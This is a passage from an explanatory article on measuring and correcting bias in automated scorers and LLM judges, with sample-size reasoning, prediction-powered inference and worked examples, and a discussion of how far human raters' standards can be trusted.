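A small sample is therefore enough to find a large failure. Certifying that a scorer meets the 0.10 limit takes more items, because with 138 items even a measured gap of zero would only just rule out a bias of 0.10. If raters find a new population's work harder to score, the test needs even more items.

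Because c varies, it is better to estimate it than to assume a value. Loukina and colleagues had six spoken answers from each person and found no sign that the errors clustered by speaker. When the answers come from language models, each model counts as one person, so 1,000 answers from one model don't show how accurately the judge will score another model's answers.

Extra ratings of the same items don't count as extra items. *From Geometry to Behavior* collected 1,318 ratings but averaged them into one score for each of 90 items before calculating any correlations.

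For a fixed number of ratings, collecting one rating on each of many items measures level bias more precisely than collecting many ratings on a few items, provided that raters are assigned at random and mixed evenly across groups. Having two or more people rate some of the items is still worthwhile, because otherwise the correlation can't be corrected for noise.

### Correcting a group's average

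Once a team has some ratings, it can use them to correct the scorer's average for a whole group. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) traces the method, prediction-powered inference, to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The idea is to accept that the judge is biased, measure the bias on a small rated sample, and subtract it. In the form that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses, the corrected average is

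$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(M_j - H_j)$$

The first term is the machine's average on N unrated items. The second is its average error on n rated ones.

Suppose a scorer gives 1,000 unrated children's drawings an average of 3.40. On 50 others, chosen at random from the same collection, the scorer averages 3.45 and raters average 2.95. The scorer's estimated bias is 0.50, so the corrected average for the 1,000 drawings is 2.90.

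If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, the machine's scores 0.8 and the differences between them 0.6, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8^2}{1000} + \frac{0.6^2}{50}} = 0.089$$

which gives a 95% margin of about 0.17. The 50 ratings alone would give 2.95 with a margin of 0.28. The machine's scores have made 50 ratings about as informative as 128.

That gain depends on how well the scorer ranks the new group. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* gives the effective number of ratings as

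$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - r^2\left(1 - n/N_{\text{total}}\right)}$$

where r is the correlation between machine and human scores on the rated items. It recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge not worth using below about 0.2. By that rule, Nath and colleagues' drawing scorers would be just short of the target for children, with an r² of about 0.35, and useless for DALL-E 2, at 0.09. In its simplest form, the correction can even be less precise than the ratings alone when r is low. A newer version avoids most of this by giving a poor judge less weight.

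The rated items must be a random sample of the group whose average is being corrected, so a bias measured on adults can't be used to correct children's scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a related estimator for right-or-wrong judgments. It can stay accurate when the share of wrong answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates on right answers and on wrong answers stay the same. That assumption fails if the judge is more likely to mark a new model's wrong answers as correct than the old model's.

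The correction also doesn't fix individual scores. Subtracting 0.50 from every child's score leaves the order unchanged, and in the example each corrected score could still easily be a point too high or too low. The correction could also make some scores worse. If the scorer overrates scribblers by one point and scores the other half of the children correctly, subtracting 0.50 leaves the scribblers half a point too high and puts everyone else half a point too low. A researcher could still report the group's average, but a teacher shouldn't use the scores to choose pupils.

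### Advice for language-model judges

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* advises researchers to correct for bias in this way no matter how good the agreement looks. In its simulations, judges with a kappa of 0.81 on yes-or-no ratings produced false findings about 37% of the time, compared with the intended 5%. The risk peaked at high agreement, plausibly because a precise judge has little random error, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant.

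The guide sets a minimum of 30 human ratings in each condition being compared, and its software does not run the correction with fewer than 15. These numbers are minimums for the method to work, but with 30 ratings and a scorer like the one in the sample-size table, the margin of error on a group's bias would be about 0.21 standard deviations, twice the usual limit for a group.

Researchers should also keep the ratings used for the correction separate from any used to improve the judge, including by reading through disagreements and adjusting the prompt. If the same ratings serve both purposes, the judge will look better on those items than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. The guide's checklist for publication includes the exact model and prompt, how the researchers chose the rated items, and the judge's correlation with human ratings in every condition.

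Studies often compare how well an automated judge agrees with the panel's median and how well the raters agree with one another. This favours the judge, because a median contains less noise than one person's rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each rater with the median of the others. On three software-engineering benchmarks, the judges found best in the original studies all did worse overall than this human baseline. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges did not consistently improve the results.

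Selecting test items because human raters disagreed on them automatically makes the raters look bad. This could explain why some automated judges had seemed better than people on the items where people disagreed most. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage. The same could happen with a group whose work is hard to rate. Human raters in Dumas and colleagues' study disagreed slightly more about younger children's ideas, so an automated judge could seem to match people best on the work that people find hardest to rate.

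### When the raters have different standards

Every method so far treats the human ratings as correct on average. McCaffrey and colleagues say this requires evidence that the raters follow the scoring rules, that they are not biased as a group, and that work is assigned to them effectively at random. Loukina and colleagues acknowledge that their raters could have been biased but set that possibility aside for simplicity.

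If raters give children's drawings an extra half point for effort, a scorer that copies this bonus will do better on the regression, the standardised difference and the held-out group test than one that ignores age. Prediction-powered inference would produce an average for children that is half a point too high, with a narrow margin of error.

Hiding who made the work doesn't stop raters from adjusting their scores for the maker's group if they can guess the group from a small child's lines or a second-language writer's missing articles. Adding more raters doesn't help either if they all make the same adjustment.

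Comparing a judge with a second panel can show that a result depends on the choice of panel, but not which panel is right. In Narayanan's study, the judge agreed with experts and crowdworkers to different degrees, and making it 64 times larger did not close the gap. Narayanan concludes that researchers should always name the panel behind an agreement figure.

Researchers can test whether raters make allowances for an artist's age by showing the same drawing to two groups of raters and telling one group that the artist is a child and the other that the artist is an adult. If the ratings differ, the stated age influences them. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the scores are for.

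Evidence from outside the ratings can sometimes help test a judge. Williamson and colleagues list associations with independent measures as part of the evidence a scorer needs. For an exam essay, these measures could be later grades, although teachers' grades may contain the same bias. For adults' creativity, researchers have used real-world achievements, but a six-year-old has few of them, and it is hard to define what counts as one for a language model.
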